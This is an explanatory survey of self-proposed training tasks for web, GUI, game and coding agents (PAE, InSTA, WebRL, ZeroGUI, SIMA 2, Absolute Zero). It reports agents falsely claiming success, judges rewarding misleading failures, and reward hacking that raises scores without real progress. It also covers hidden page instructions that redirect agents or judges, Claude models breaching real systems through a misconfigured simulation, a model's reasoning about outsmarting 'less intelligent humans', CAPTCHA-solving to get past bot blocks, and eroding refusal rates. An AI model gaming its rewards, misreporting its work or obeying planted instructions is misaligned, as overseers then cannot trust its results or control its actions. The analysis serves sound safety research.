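The filter recognises each kind of site equally well across all three rows, and its accuracy hardly changes, but the share of unsuitable sites among those it admits ranges from one in 500 to nearly one in six. A balanced test can estimate how often the filter makes each kind of mistake, but the share of unsuitable sites in the final set also depends on how common they are among the sites it screens.

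Llama 3.1 70B rejected about 85% of the million sites, so most were probably unsuitable. It rejected all 50 unsuitable sites in the test, but a filter that misses 2% of unsuitable sites would also reject all 50 about 36% of the time. If 800,000 of the million sites were unsuitable, a 2% miss rate would admit 16,000 of them, or about one in nine of the sites InSTA kept. Many would be harmless, such as sites that require an account. The researchers could have estimated how many unsuitable sites got through by having people visit a random sample of the admitted sites.

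### Practising on other people's websites

Unlike a maze, a live website can change between attempts without the designers changing it. Zhou and colleagues dropped two of WebVoyager's original 15 sites, Google Flights and Booking, because updates had made their tasks impossible. They warn that some of their results may not be exactly reproducible. InSTA records each attempt once and trains on the recordings, so later changes to a site don't disrupt training, though they can make the recordings outdated. Yang and colleagues removed unstable sites and discarded any task on which all of the agent's attempts got the same score, which also removed many failures caused by the sites.

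Actions on a live site can also affect other people. An agent that practises posting comments leaves them for others to read, and one that practises buying may place a real order. PAE's prompt for live sites requires tasks that don't need the user to sign in, which indirectly rules out most purchases and posts. Zhou and colleagues explicitly forbade changes to a site only in the prompt for the privately hosted forum and shop, where a change would affect nobody outside the experiment.

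InSTA's prompt forbids tasks that change the web, but unlike AutoRT, InSTA has no second check on the finished task. Trabucco and colleagues also set firmer limits of one task per site and at most 10 actions. Activity on each site averaged about 30 seconds. PAE collected 4,096 attempts in each round of training on its 13 sites, or about 315 per site if spread evenly.

Trabucco and colleagues note that agents can affect a shop just by browsing it, because their visits distort its visitor statistics, which can influence prices and decisions about products. They argue that training on live sites, as PAE does, takes bandwidth from real users and risks filling the web with poor model output. They propose a standard file, agents.txt, in which site owners could say whether agents may visit and how often. Owners could also direct agents to a practice area with simulated data. Many sites currently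 try to block automated visitors, and Yang and colleagues follow a testing procedure that uses a browser service to get past some of these barriers by solving CAPTCHAs.

The rule against changing anything makes the training narrower. InSTA's most common tasks include searching for news, recipes and products. An agent trained on them gets plenty of practice at finding information but little at booking a table or editing a profile, which its users may also want.

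Another hazard is that a page can contain instructions, perhaps hidden, for the agent to open another site or for the judge to accept that the agent has succeeded. If the agent followed such an instruction and still completed its task, training could reinforce that behavior along with the useful actions. A proposer that receives only a site's name avoids this hazard because it never reads the page, but the agent and the judge both do.

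Neither PAE nor InSTA has a specific check for planted instructions. PAE's prompt for the judge warns that the agent may invent answers, but describes the screenshots as authentic. Trabucco and colleagues mention that attackers could take over web agents, and they suggest processing the training data to guard against this. InSTA's safety check removes some harmful sites, but it can't detect a malicious sentence on a site with a respectable name.

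### Tasks grown from failures

Privately hosted copies of websites avoid some of these hazards. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used WebArena's copies of five kinds of site and, unlike PAE and InSTA, adapted the tasks to the agent's progress. After each phase of training, a language model wrote new instructions based on the ones the agent had failed to carry out.

A critic network, trained to predict the agent's chance of success, then scores each new instruction from the starting page. WebRL keeps instructions that score between 0.05 and 0.75, which removes tasks that look hopeless or nearly mastered. People then read the remaining instructions and remove any that are clearly unreasonable or impossible.

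The human check is useful because WebRL generates new tasks from ones the agent failed, which will always include the impossible ones. The critic should give impossible tasks low scores, but it may overrate one that resembles a task the agent can do.

WebRL raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B on 165 test tasks from 4.8% to 42.4%. The same model reached 20.6% with human demonstrations alone and 30.3% with DigiRL, which trains it on a fixed set of tasks. Qi and colleagues credit the adaptive tasks for much of the advantage over DigiRL, but WebRL also updates the agent differently, so the tasks may explain only part of it. People can read the new instructions for five sites between phases, but that would be much harder for InSTA's 146,746.

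### Copies of thousands of sites

*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework developed at Apple that is meant to combine the safety of copied websites with more of the web's variety. The framework builds training sites in two ways.

The first is to record a real site. While an agent browses, the system saves everything the site sends to the browser, then later plays it back without a network connection. Some requests contain a timestamp or session code that differs on every visit, so the system learns to ignore those parts when it looks up the saved response. The tasks come from InSTA's pool. Kar and colleagues kept 15,600 sites and tasks that an agent could complete using the recording alone. This check removes broken copies and impossible tasks, but also anything too hard for the agent that did the checking.

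The second way is to have a coding agent, Claude Code, write new websites. For each site, the designers specify a skill, such as choosing a date, and the system draws a subject and a visual style at random from long lists. Without these random choices, the sites became too similar. Claude Code also writes at least 10 tasks per site and checks its work with screenshots. The training set has 2,560 of these sites and 44,227 tasks. The tasks can include actions that InSTA forbids, because nothing the agent does on these sites affects anyone else. In one task, the agent changes a motocross rider's number and team name on a profile page and saves the changes.

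This protection depends on the copy being cut off from the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems because a misconfiguration had connected a supposed simulation to the internet, although people, rather than the models, had set those tasks.

Kar and colleagues tested their agents on live sites. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of varied web tasks, training raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 28.6% to 39.2% with the invented sites and to 35.3% with the recorded ones. On a shopping benchmark, training with the recorded sites did slightly better, at 35.8% against 34.2%. The copies also respond faster, so training with the invented sites was 30% to 40% quicker overall.

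A recording of a website is a partial snapshot that never updates, and an invented site lacks some of the complexity of a real one. The system also still has to visit the live site to make a recording.

Other researchers still train on the live web but select tasks more carefully. *WebGym* (2026) assembled 292,000 tasks, including some from PAE and InSTA, and used reinforcement learning to raise an agent's success rate on its test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%. Yang and colleagues filtered this collection to remove near-duplicates, unstable sites and tasks that overlapped with their tests. After a short warm-up on demonstrations, they trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on only about 2,200 of the tasks, and it reached 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web. That is well above Weblica's result, but the two projects used different starting models and training methods, so the gap doesn't show that live sites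 are better for training.

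## ZeroGUI and SIMA 2: models that judge whether self-set tasks are done

Tests of computer agents usually include a script for each task that checks whether the agent completed it. For a task such as exporting a document as a PDF, the script checks whether the PDF exists. People have to write and debug these scripts, which is manageable for a few hundred tasks. But a model that proposes tasks can generate thousands of new ones, all without checking scripts.

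The proposer could write the checks too, as in OMNI-EPIC, but people agreed with that system's success code less than three-quarters of the time. The alternative is a general success detector, a model that takes a written description of any task and a record of the attempt, usually screenshots or video, and judges whether the agent succeeded. PAE and InSTA both relied on one. Designers who use a general detector choose the model, its inputs and its instructions instead of defining success for each task.

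### Tasks written from a screenshot

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to operate the graphical user interface (GUI) of a desktop computer or phone by looking at the screen. The proposer, GPT-4o, receives a screenshot of the starting state and a list of example tasks, then writes ten desktop tasks or five phone tasks at once. The prompt specifies that tasks should be achievable from that screen, take at least three steps and be possible to judge by watching the attempt. They should also follow the "content, type, and distribution" of the examples without repeating them.

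Some of the generated tasks closely resemble test tasks. One generated phone task changes a transaction on May 3 from an expense to income, with a new amount and note. A task in the AndroidLab test makes the opposite change to a transaction on May 2. Other generated tasks, such as speeding up a video, use features that the tests don't cover. The examples improved the trained agent's performance. On three desktop applications that the researchers used for comparisons, its success rate was 27.2% with the full method, 22.3% without examples, and 24.1% when the proposer wrote one task at a time.

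The agent attempts each task 64 times, and the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. Training skips any task on which every attempt got the same score. In a second stage, the agent trains on the test tasks themselves, with rewards from the same judge rather than the official checks.

The table shows success rates on OSWorld, a test with 369 desktop tasks, for an agent called UI-TARS-7B.

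| Training | All tasks | Feasible tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 11.3% |
| Generated tasks | 18.2% | 14.7% |
| Test tasks | 18.2% | 14.4% |
| Generated tasks, then test tasks | 20.2% | 15.8% |

On the full test, training on generated tasks alone added only half a point, which is less than the variation between test runs, though the gain on feasible tasks was clearer. The best result includes practice on the test tasks, so it partly reflects adaptation to them. On AndroidLab, the full method raised the success rate from 45.7% to 47.5%.

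### What the judge should see

Yang and colleagues labelled a random sample of attempts by hand, ran four versions of the judge on it, and trained an agent with each version. They measured precision, the share of approved attempts that had succeeded, and recall, the share of successful attempts that the judge approved. The two "rewards" columns below apply these figures to a hypothetical batch of 100 attempts, 20 of which succeeded.

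| What the judge received | Precision | Recall | Correct rewards | Wrong rewards | Trained agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 47.5% | 40.4% | 8 | 9 | low |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 12 | 11 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's own account | 44.3% | 74.5% | 15 | 19 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, with four votes | 61.5% | 51.1% | 10 | 6 | 27.2% |

The judge that read the agent's account approves 74.5% of the 20 successes, or about 15. Those 15 are only 44.3% of its approvals, so it must approve about 34 attempts in total. The other 19 are failures, which means about 56% of the rewards it gives are wrong.

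The account is misleading because agents sometimes report success when they have failed. ZeroGUI's final version hides the account from the judge and asks for four separate verdicts, rewarding the attempt only if all four are positive. About 38 of every 100 rewards are still wrong. This version gives a third fewer correct rewards than the judge that read the account, but two-thirds fewer wrong ones, and it produced a better agent. The researchers conclude that wrongly rewarding a failure does more harm than missing a success, probably because the agent learns more from rewarded attempts.

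Four votes are less strict than they sound. Voting reduced the wrong rewards in the invented batch from 11 to 6. A judge that approves 11 of 80 failures would approve fewer than one in a thousand of them four times in a row if its verdicts were independent. But the verdicts come from one model looking at the same pictures, so it repeats most of its mistakes. (These are votes on whether an attempt succeeded, unlike the votes among a solver's own answers that a later section covers.)

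The judge also influences which tasks stay in training. If a generated task is accidentally impossible, all 64 attempts fail and the task should drop out. But if the judge wrongly approved 5% of failures at random, there would be a 96% chance that at least one attempt would pass. The task would then stay in training, and every reward it produced would be wrong.

### Forgetting which tasks are impossible

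OSWorld includes 30 tasks that are impossible by design, which an agent passes by declaring failure. The scores in the first table imply that UI-TARS recognised about 90% of them before training, just under 60% after training on the generated tasks alone, and about 70% after both stages.

Yang and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may not know particular programs well enough to tell when a task can't be done, and wrong rewards may make the agent overconfident. The original 90% may also overstate how well the untrained agent recognized impossible tasks, since an agent that gives up easily will do well on them. The untrained agent completed only 11.3% of the feasible tasks.

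The researchers had already tried to prevent this loss by having the proposer write some deliberately impossible tasks. On the three comparison applications, agents that practised on these recognised 41.3% of the impossible test tasks, compared with 22.1% for agents that didn't, and did slightly better on feasible tasks. But the overall decline from 90% to 70% happened even though the agents had practised on impossible tasks.

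### Judging steps, outcomes or code

PAE earlier compared three ways of judging a web agent, all using Claude 3 Sonnet. In the version it adopted, the model judges only the outcome. In the second, the model judges whether each step brings the agent closer to the goal, and the agent is trained to imitate every approved step. In the third, the model is given three examples of checking code and writes code to check each task.

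Judging the outcome worked best. Zhou and colleagues found that the step-by-step judge was too "generous" and made up more details, perhaps because a single step is harder to assess than a finished result. The agent trained with it ended up worse than before training. The generated code was too strict. It often required the agent to reach a web address that didn't exist, which made most tasks impossible to learn.

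People also reviewed 200 attempts by each of several agents. Their verdicts differed from the outcome judge's in 8.6% of cases, but the overall success rates they gave the agents differed from the judge's by only 1.7% on average. Wrong approvals and wrong rejections partly cancel out in an average, so the smaller figure is the relevant one for ranking agents. In training, the agent imitates every attempt the judge approves, so wrong rejections don't offset wrong approvals. If an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts and all the errors are wrong approvals, then at an error rate of 8.6%, 30% of the approved attempts are failures.

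PAE's judge reads the agent's answer, whereas ZeroGUI's judge doesn't see what the agent writes. Many web tasks require the agent to report a piece of information, so a judge can't mark them without reading the answer.

### Why a judge gets worse during training

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed sample of attempts. Training then changes the attempts by making rewarded behaviour more common, including behaviour that the judge rewarded by mistake.

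Suppose an agent sometimes fails in a way that looks like success, perhaps by opening the right menu without saving the change. The judge always approves these misleading failures but judges every other attempt correctly. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the number of real successes and triples the number of misleading failures, because the failures are easier to learn.

| Per 100 attempts | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
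|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Misleading failures | 5 | 15 | 45 |
| Obvious failures | 85 | 65 | 15 |
| Attempts approved | 15 | 35 | 85 |
| Judge's accuracy | 95% | 85% | 55% |

The judge hasn't changed, but its accuracy has fallen from 95% to 55%. Someone watching only the rewards would think the agent succeeded 85% of the time.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an extreme case from real training. An agent practised a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a vision-language model, which often gave a reward before the task was complete. The rewards increased during training, but the agent never completed the task.

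Rule-based checks are imperfect too. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, point out that a rule can't list every valid answer, may stop working when an application is updated, and goes out of date when, say, a company appoints a new chief executive. They compared verdicts from rules and from a model on about 1,000 attempts. The two disagreed on 71, and people who reviewed those cases without knowing which verdict came from the model sided with it more often.

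ZeroGUI's judge did better with all the screenshots than with only the last one, but Wan and colleagues found that extra screenshots can distract a model from the decisive one. To avoid this, their own judge, SeekJudge, turns the attempt into a written timeline, then picks individual screenshots to examine closely. It also gives partial credit.

They trained two agents on OSWorld tasks from three domains, tested them on other tasks, and scored them with the rule-based checks. On average, agents trained with SeekJudge had a success rate 3.3 points higher than agents trained with the checks, while agents trained with an existing judge called CUAJudge did slightly worse than those trained with the checks. This suggests that a learned judge can replace hand-written checks in some settings. But people wrote these tasks, so the experiment doesn't test whether SeekJudge works on the vague or impossible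 tasks that a proposer may write.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) lists ZeroGUI's unanimous voting as one way to reduce wrong rewards. Another, used by WebRL, is to train the judge on the agent's recent attempts so that it keeps up with changes in the agent's behaviour. Keeping a judge reliable through prolonged training is still an open problem, according to the survey.

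### SIMA 2: Gemini sets the tasks and scores them

Google DeepMind applied the same approach to video games. SIMA 2, an agent built on Google's Gemini language model, plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It learned first from recordings of people playing, then through reinforcement learning on tasks with programmed checks. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) tested whether the agent could then improve in unfamiliar worlds on tasks that Gemini set.

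One Gemini model, the task setter, watches the game and gives the agent instructions that the agent can likely carry out from its current position. Designers can steer the task setter through its prompt, and can also give it the agent's evaluation results so that it sets more practice on weak skills. Another Gemini model watches a video of each attempt and uses a rubric to score it from 0 to 100 on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of at least 50 counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

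The SIMA Team wrote the rubric by adjusting the prompt until the scores matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. Tuning a judge on a small dataset can make it look more accurate than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge for software agents matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. The SIMA Team doesn't report how often its judge is wrong.

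The main experiments used ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not been trained on. In one, the agent practised a fixed set of tasks such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop menu. At first it passed less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

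The same judge gave those scores and the training rewards, so the scores could have risen partly because the agent learned what the judge approves. The team had programs that could check some ASKA tasks by reading on-screen text, but it presents these results only as the judge's scores. The comparison with people is also flawed because the rubric deducts points for unnecessary actions, which a person may take without failing the task.

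The other ASKA experiment is more convincing because it showed progress in the game itself, which doesn't depend on the judge's scores. The task setter chose the tasks, with a prompt to focus on skills needed to progress in the game: gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building. At first the agent struggled with the crafting menu, so the task setter gave it more practice there. In the test, people told the agent what to do at each stage of the game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

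The team also used Genie 3, a model that generates an explorable world from a text description. These worlds have no underlying game code that records where objects are, so a judge that works from images is especially useful. The agent practised in city scenes, mostly by navigating to objects such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its performance, again scored by Gemini, improved on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

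Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes this process as working "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". That is true of the new practice data, but people still chose the worlds, told the task setter what to focus on and decided what the rubric should reward. The company says the agent has a short memory and struggles with precise control, complex scenes and long tasks that require it to verify its goal. It gave access only to a small group of academics and game developers, and mentions self-improvement as a particular reason for care.

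### Reading the program's state

A judge that works from images has to infer what happened inside the program. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-GENESIS*, avoid this by rebuilding part of an application so that code can inspect its state directly. They worked with WeChat mini-apps, which handle things like food orders and taxi bookings inside the Chinese messaging service. An agent first attempts a task in the real app. A coding model then uses screenshots from that attempt to write a small imitation of the app for that one task and a function that calculates the reward.

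Their example is an order for a beef burger without onions. The reward is

r = α × [burger in the cart] + (1 − α) × [no onions in the cart]

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. With α = 0.5, a burger with onions earns 0.5. As written, however, an empty cart also earns 0.5, because it contains no onions. Code applies a rule consistently even if the rule is wrong.

The coding model reviews its work and writes a test that carries out the task correctly and checks that the reward appears. It has five tries to produce an app that passes. This catches tasks that can't be completed, but it won't show whether an app also gives the reward for doing nothing. Of the 1,118 apps, 17.35% failed all five times. The researchers kept the last version of each so that the tasks would match those in their comparison with real apps.

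Four agents were compared on 149 tasks. The vision judge and the code assessed attempts in the rebuilt apps, and people assessed attempts in the real apps.

| Agent | Vision judge | Code | People, real apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.8% | 38.9% | 36.9% |
| Trained in real apps with a vision judge | 63.8% | 44.3% | 40.9% |
| Trained in rebuilt apps with a vision judge | 69.8% | 47.7% | 41.6% |
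| Trained in rebuilt apps with code | 71.8% | 49.0% | 42.3% |

The vision judge approved far more attempts than the code did. In one case, it missed that the agent had chosen the wrong stops for a taxi ride. It also gave the first two agents the same success rate, although the second had improved according to both the code and the human reviewers. But the table is weak evidence that code trains better agents, because the difference between 41.6% and 42.3% is a single task out of 149. The clearer advantage is cost, since the rebuilt apps cost about $300 in total to make, while a round of training in real apps cost over $28,000.

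### Comparing with a known goal screen

*GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the real phone apps but gives the judge an example of a successful result. GPT-4o writes tasks from screenshots of an app and carries them out, which also fills the app with data and creates new starting points. Later tasks extend, combine or alter the ones it has completed. For each attempt that passes a filter, the system saves the last screen and marks the parts that matter for the task. During training, the judge compares the agent's current screen with this marked reference and reads the history of the agent's actions.

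On more than 300 attempts at phone tasks, this method was right 91.5% of the time, averaged over four judging models. Three earlier judges that didn't use a reference averaged between 68.3% and 77.6%. One of them, StepCritic, rarely rejected a success but approved many failures. As in ZeroGUI, training on these rewards produced a worse agent, even though the rewards rose quickly.

Hand-written rules still worked better than GSAR's rewards. An agent trained on 42 tasks from AndroidWorld, a test with a checking program for each task, improved from 26.7% to 30.2% with GSAR's rewards and to 32.8% with the rules.

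A saved goal screen also narrows what counts as success. Zhang and colleagues note that a task may have several valid end states, but GSAR stores only one. After a deletion, there may be nothing on the screen to mark, and on a question task the agent may be rewarded before it has given the right answer. If the filter lets a failed attempt through, the judge will compare every later attempt with a wrong reference.

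The method also favours tasks that GPT-4o can already do, because a task it can't complete produces no goal screen. People had to carry out some of the harder tasks themselves to provide goal screens.

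## Absolute Zero: coding problems checked by running them

Questions about computer programs are easier to mark than screenshots of an agent's work, because running a program on an input produces the correct output. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) relied on this to train a language model on coding problems the model wrote for itself. In their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), a single model both proposes and solves problems in Python. A Python executor runs the programs to screen the proposed problems and check the answers.

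### Three questions about one program

Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out whichever of the three is missing. In one published example, the program takes a list of numbers and a target, and returns every pair from the list whose product is the target. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and the target 10, it returns the pair (2, 5). This program could appear in three types of problem:

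- In a deduction problem, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In an abduction problem, the solver sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Any input that gives the right output counts, such as the list 2, 5 with the target 10.
- In an induction problem, the solver sees some inputs with their outputs, plus a short message from the proposer about what the program does. It has to write a program that also gives the right outputs for inputs it hasn't seen.

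### From proposal to reward

Suppose AZR proposes the example as a deduction problem. The model first receives a prompt with six earlier problems and instructions to write a different one. The new program should change its data in several steps, and predicting its output should take "deep algorithmic reasoning". The model replies with the program and the input.

The filter then makes three checks. First, it runs the program and rejects it if there is an error or no result. Here the result is (2, 5), which becomes the correct answer. Next, it rejects any program that mentions one of 15 forbidden modules, which are ready-made pieces of Python code for things like random numbers, dates and starting other programs. Finally, it rejects the program if two runs give different results.

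These checks have gaps. A program that flips a fair coin gives the same result twice half the time, so the third check depends on the ban on random numbers. The published code also calls the function twice in one Python session, so it could miss results that change only when Python restarts, such as the order of items in some collections. Zhao and colleagues give shutil, a module that can delete whole folders, as an example of what they restrict, but it isn't on their published list. They recommend a separate code-running service for better safety.

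A problem that passes goes into a store, whatever reward it receives. The store supplies examples for later prompts, and extra practice problems when there are too few new ones. The model attempts the problem eight times to estimate its success rate, which determines the proposer's reward. As solver, the model receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a reply in the wrong format. A proposal that fails the filter also counts as wrongly formatted. Training then updates the model on both roles, comparing each reward with the average for the same role and type of problem.

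### What the proposer's reward favours

If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

- 0 if s is 0 or 1,
- 1 − s otherwise.

The table shows this calculation for eight attempts. The last column shows an alternative reward, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

| Successes in eight attempts | AZR's reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
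| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives the highest reward for a problem that the solver gets right only once, though Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of "moderate difficulty" get the most. The reward is much lower for a problem the solver gets right half the time, where learnability, p(1 − p), would be highest.

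The proposer can't reliably produce problems with exactly one success, though, because the count varies by chance. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

where the second term removes the reward for problems on which all eight attempts fail. At p = 1/8, this happens about a third of the time, and the average reward is 0.53. At p = 1/2, the average is 0.50. The highest average, 0.65, comes at a success rate of about 26%. In practice, then, the reward favours problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

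Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested AZR with the alternative reward, which aims for problems of medium difficulty. This lowered the final validation accuracy by 2%.

### Gains by model size

AZR trained only on questions about Python programs. Zhao and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks for writing code and six for mathematics, and the table shows its average scores before and after training.

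| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |

The larger Qwen models gained more, but almost all of the difference was in mathematics. Coding scores rose by 4 or 5 points at every size. The 7B model averaged 50.4 overall, 1.8 points more than the best comparable model of the time, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems.

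Most of the gain doesn't depend on training the proposer. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, using the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B, the average rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. *CompassPlay* includes a similar comparison with the 7B coding model and different tests. Training only the solver raised the coding average from 46.6 to 55.0 and the mathematics average from 40.5 to 48.0. The full AZR method reached 56.9 in coding and 47.7 in mathematics. There was only one solver-only run, so the small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

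A reward that specified more about what to practise led to better results. For each proposed problem, *CompassPlay* calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make a correct solution more likely. It does the same for 32 human-written mathematics problems with known solutions, and rewards the proposer according to how closely the two changes match in direction. The proposed problems were still about code, but the averages rose to 58.4 in coding and 50.4 in mathematics. The proposer never saw the 32 problems, so it couldn't copy them the way the proposer in the theorem-proving experiment copied its seed theorems. The designers regained some control over the direction of training by using a little human data.

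### What "zero data" leaves in place

"Zero data" means that AZR's training loop contains no human-written collection of problems or answers. The researchers supplied only one starting program, which returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. Human influence remains in the model's pretraining and in the researchers' choices of programming language, problem types, prompts, filter and rewards.

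Some of these choices affected the results more than the proposer's training did. The general-purpose model averaged 43.3 with deduction problems alone, instead of 46.8. It averaged 43.8 without induction problems, and the same when a fixed prompt replaced the changing examples from the store.

The starting model may also limit what self-play can achieve. Chae and colleagues compared AZR models with the models they started from, varying the number of attempts allowed per problem. The AZR models did better with few attempts, while the original models did slightly better with many. The latter difference was not statistically significant. These results suggest that self-play mostly made the models more reliable at finding answers that the original models could already find with enough attempts.

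Chae and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument. AZR's updates only change the probabilities of answers the model produces, so an answer with a probability of exactly zero can never become possible. Language models rarely assign a sequence zero probability, so in practice the argument applies to answers so unlikely that the model would almost never produce them during training.

Zhao and colleagues also describe several attempts to influence the problems that brought little or no benefit:

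- They filled the initial store with exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Coding scores started higher but levelled off at about the usual point, and mathematics scores were lower.
- They required some new programs to build on earlier ones, which should have made the problems progressively harder. The proposer often just returned the earlier program's result.
- They added rewards for complex or varied programs, which made no significant difference. By the researchers' measures, complexity and variety increased during training even without these rewards.
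- They removed comments from the programs, and performance dropped. The comments may have given the solver hints that made some difficult problems solvable.

Some programs also contained variables that gave away the answer. Removing these variables lowered performance as well, perhaps because the proposer's reward then depended on an edit hidden from it. The researchers left them in, arguing that the solver may still learn from reasoning toward an answer that is already visible. These problems pass the filter because it checks only whether the program runs properly.

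### How the problems change

To test whether AZR's problems get harder, Chae and colleagues sampled 800 deduction problems from different stages of training. They had the fully trained 7B model and its starting model attempt each problem eight times. Problems from later in training had lower success rates and longer answers. Since the same two models attempted all the problems, the change must have come from the problems.

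Chae and colleagues also ran a 3B version with a frozen proposer, in which training updated the model only as a solver. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell in every run but stayed higher with the frozen proposer. The researchers suggest that updating the model in both roles doubles the pressure on it and speeds up the loss of variety.

This proposer still changed as the solver trained, because the two shared weights. That may be why training only the solver worked almost as well as the full method, whereas using a separate frozen proposer, as Bailey and colleagues tried, did not.

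### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues report that the Llama-based model occasionally produced worrying text in its reasoning, which they call the "uh-oh moment". They print one example, from step 132 of training. While proposing a problem, the model wrote of designing an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would keep other models and "your peers" guessing. Its stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

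Much of this restates the assignment. The model was prompted to write a program whose output a "test subject" will find hard to predict, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver usually fails. The model added the phrase about "less intelligent humans" itself. The passage doesn't show that the model had a lasting aim of outsmarting people, or that it did anything beyond writing a puzzle. It also can't show that self-play was responsible, because Zhao and colleagues don't report how often such text appeared, or whether Llama wrote similar things before training. The passage does show a gap in supervision. AZR's rewards depend on the format of a reply, the program and the answers, so nothing in training discourages reasoning like this.

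A commenter in *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, worried that a proposer might discover that some problems, such as those involving hacking, are hard because the solver finds them ethically distasteful. The solver would then be rewarded for overcoming its reluctance, and might become more willing to do harm in general. Zhao and colleagues don't describe this happening.

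There is better evidence that models become less safe during this kind of training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared the published AZR models with their starting models on several safety tests and found that all the AZR models were less safe. They also repeated AZR's training on two 7B models for 200 steps, testing them every 10 steps, and found that safety declined gradually. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), three models trained to follow instructions began with refusal rates of 96–99%. After 500 steps of either AZR or another self-training method, the rates had fallen to around 70–75%, mostly in the first 200 steps.

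One likely reason is that AZR rewards the model for answering and gives it no practice at refusing. If so, reinforcement learning on human-written coding problems might have a similar effect. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that the danger comes from learning from a reward signal instead of human examples, whoever sets the tasks. Comparing models before and after self-play can't show whether the effect comes from the self-set tasks or from reinforcement learning itself.

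### Training without the filter

Pu and colleagues found that removing AZR's filter can ruin training. They used a system modelled on AZR, with a 4B model and only deduction problems, and varied three parts of it.

The first was the solver's reward. In some runs, a computer ran the program and the solver had to match its output. In others, the solver made 16 attempts, and the reward for each answer was the share of attempts that agreed with it, whether or not that answer was correct.

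The second was the proposer's reward, which was 1 minus the solver's success rate. Some runs measured success against the computer's output, and others against an output the proposer claimed was right. Unlike AZR's formula, this one gives the full reward for a problem the solver always fails.

The third was the filter, which checked for errors and inconsistent outputs. When it was off, any proposal the system could read went into the training pool.

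Pu and colleagues ran seven combinations on Python and on their own small artificial language. The language has 15 operators, such as MAX(x, y), which gives the larger of two numbers. Every valid program gives a single whole number, which is always the same for the same input. The table shows test accuracy after training.

| Filter | Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
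|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Computer | Computer | 71% | 61% |
| On | Computer | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Computer | Computer | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Computer | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Computer | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, even a solver that never learned the correct answers scored nearly as well in Python as one that had learned them. Every Python run without the filter ended close to zero, far below the model's starting score. The unfiltered models also got worse at predicting inputs and writing code, two tasks they had not practised.

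### Two routes to collapse

The unfiltered runs failed in two ways, depending on the solver's reward. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, the easiest way to earn the reward was to give the same answer in all 16 attempts. Every attempt then received the full reward, and learning stopped. Within about 200 steps, the solver's answers to a problem almost always matched but were almost never correct.

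Bad problems received higher rewards than good ones because the solver's answers were most consistent on ambiguous problems. The solver's reward therefore couldn't replace the filter in limiting the influence of bad problems on training.

When the reward depended on matching the computer's output, the training pool filled with programs with no single dependable output. The output might depend on the order in which Python happened to store some items, how it displayed decimals, or other effects of running the program. The solver could reason correctly about such a program and still fail to match the recorded output, so the reward gave it little information.

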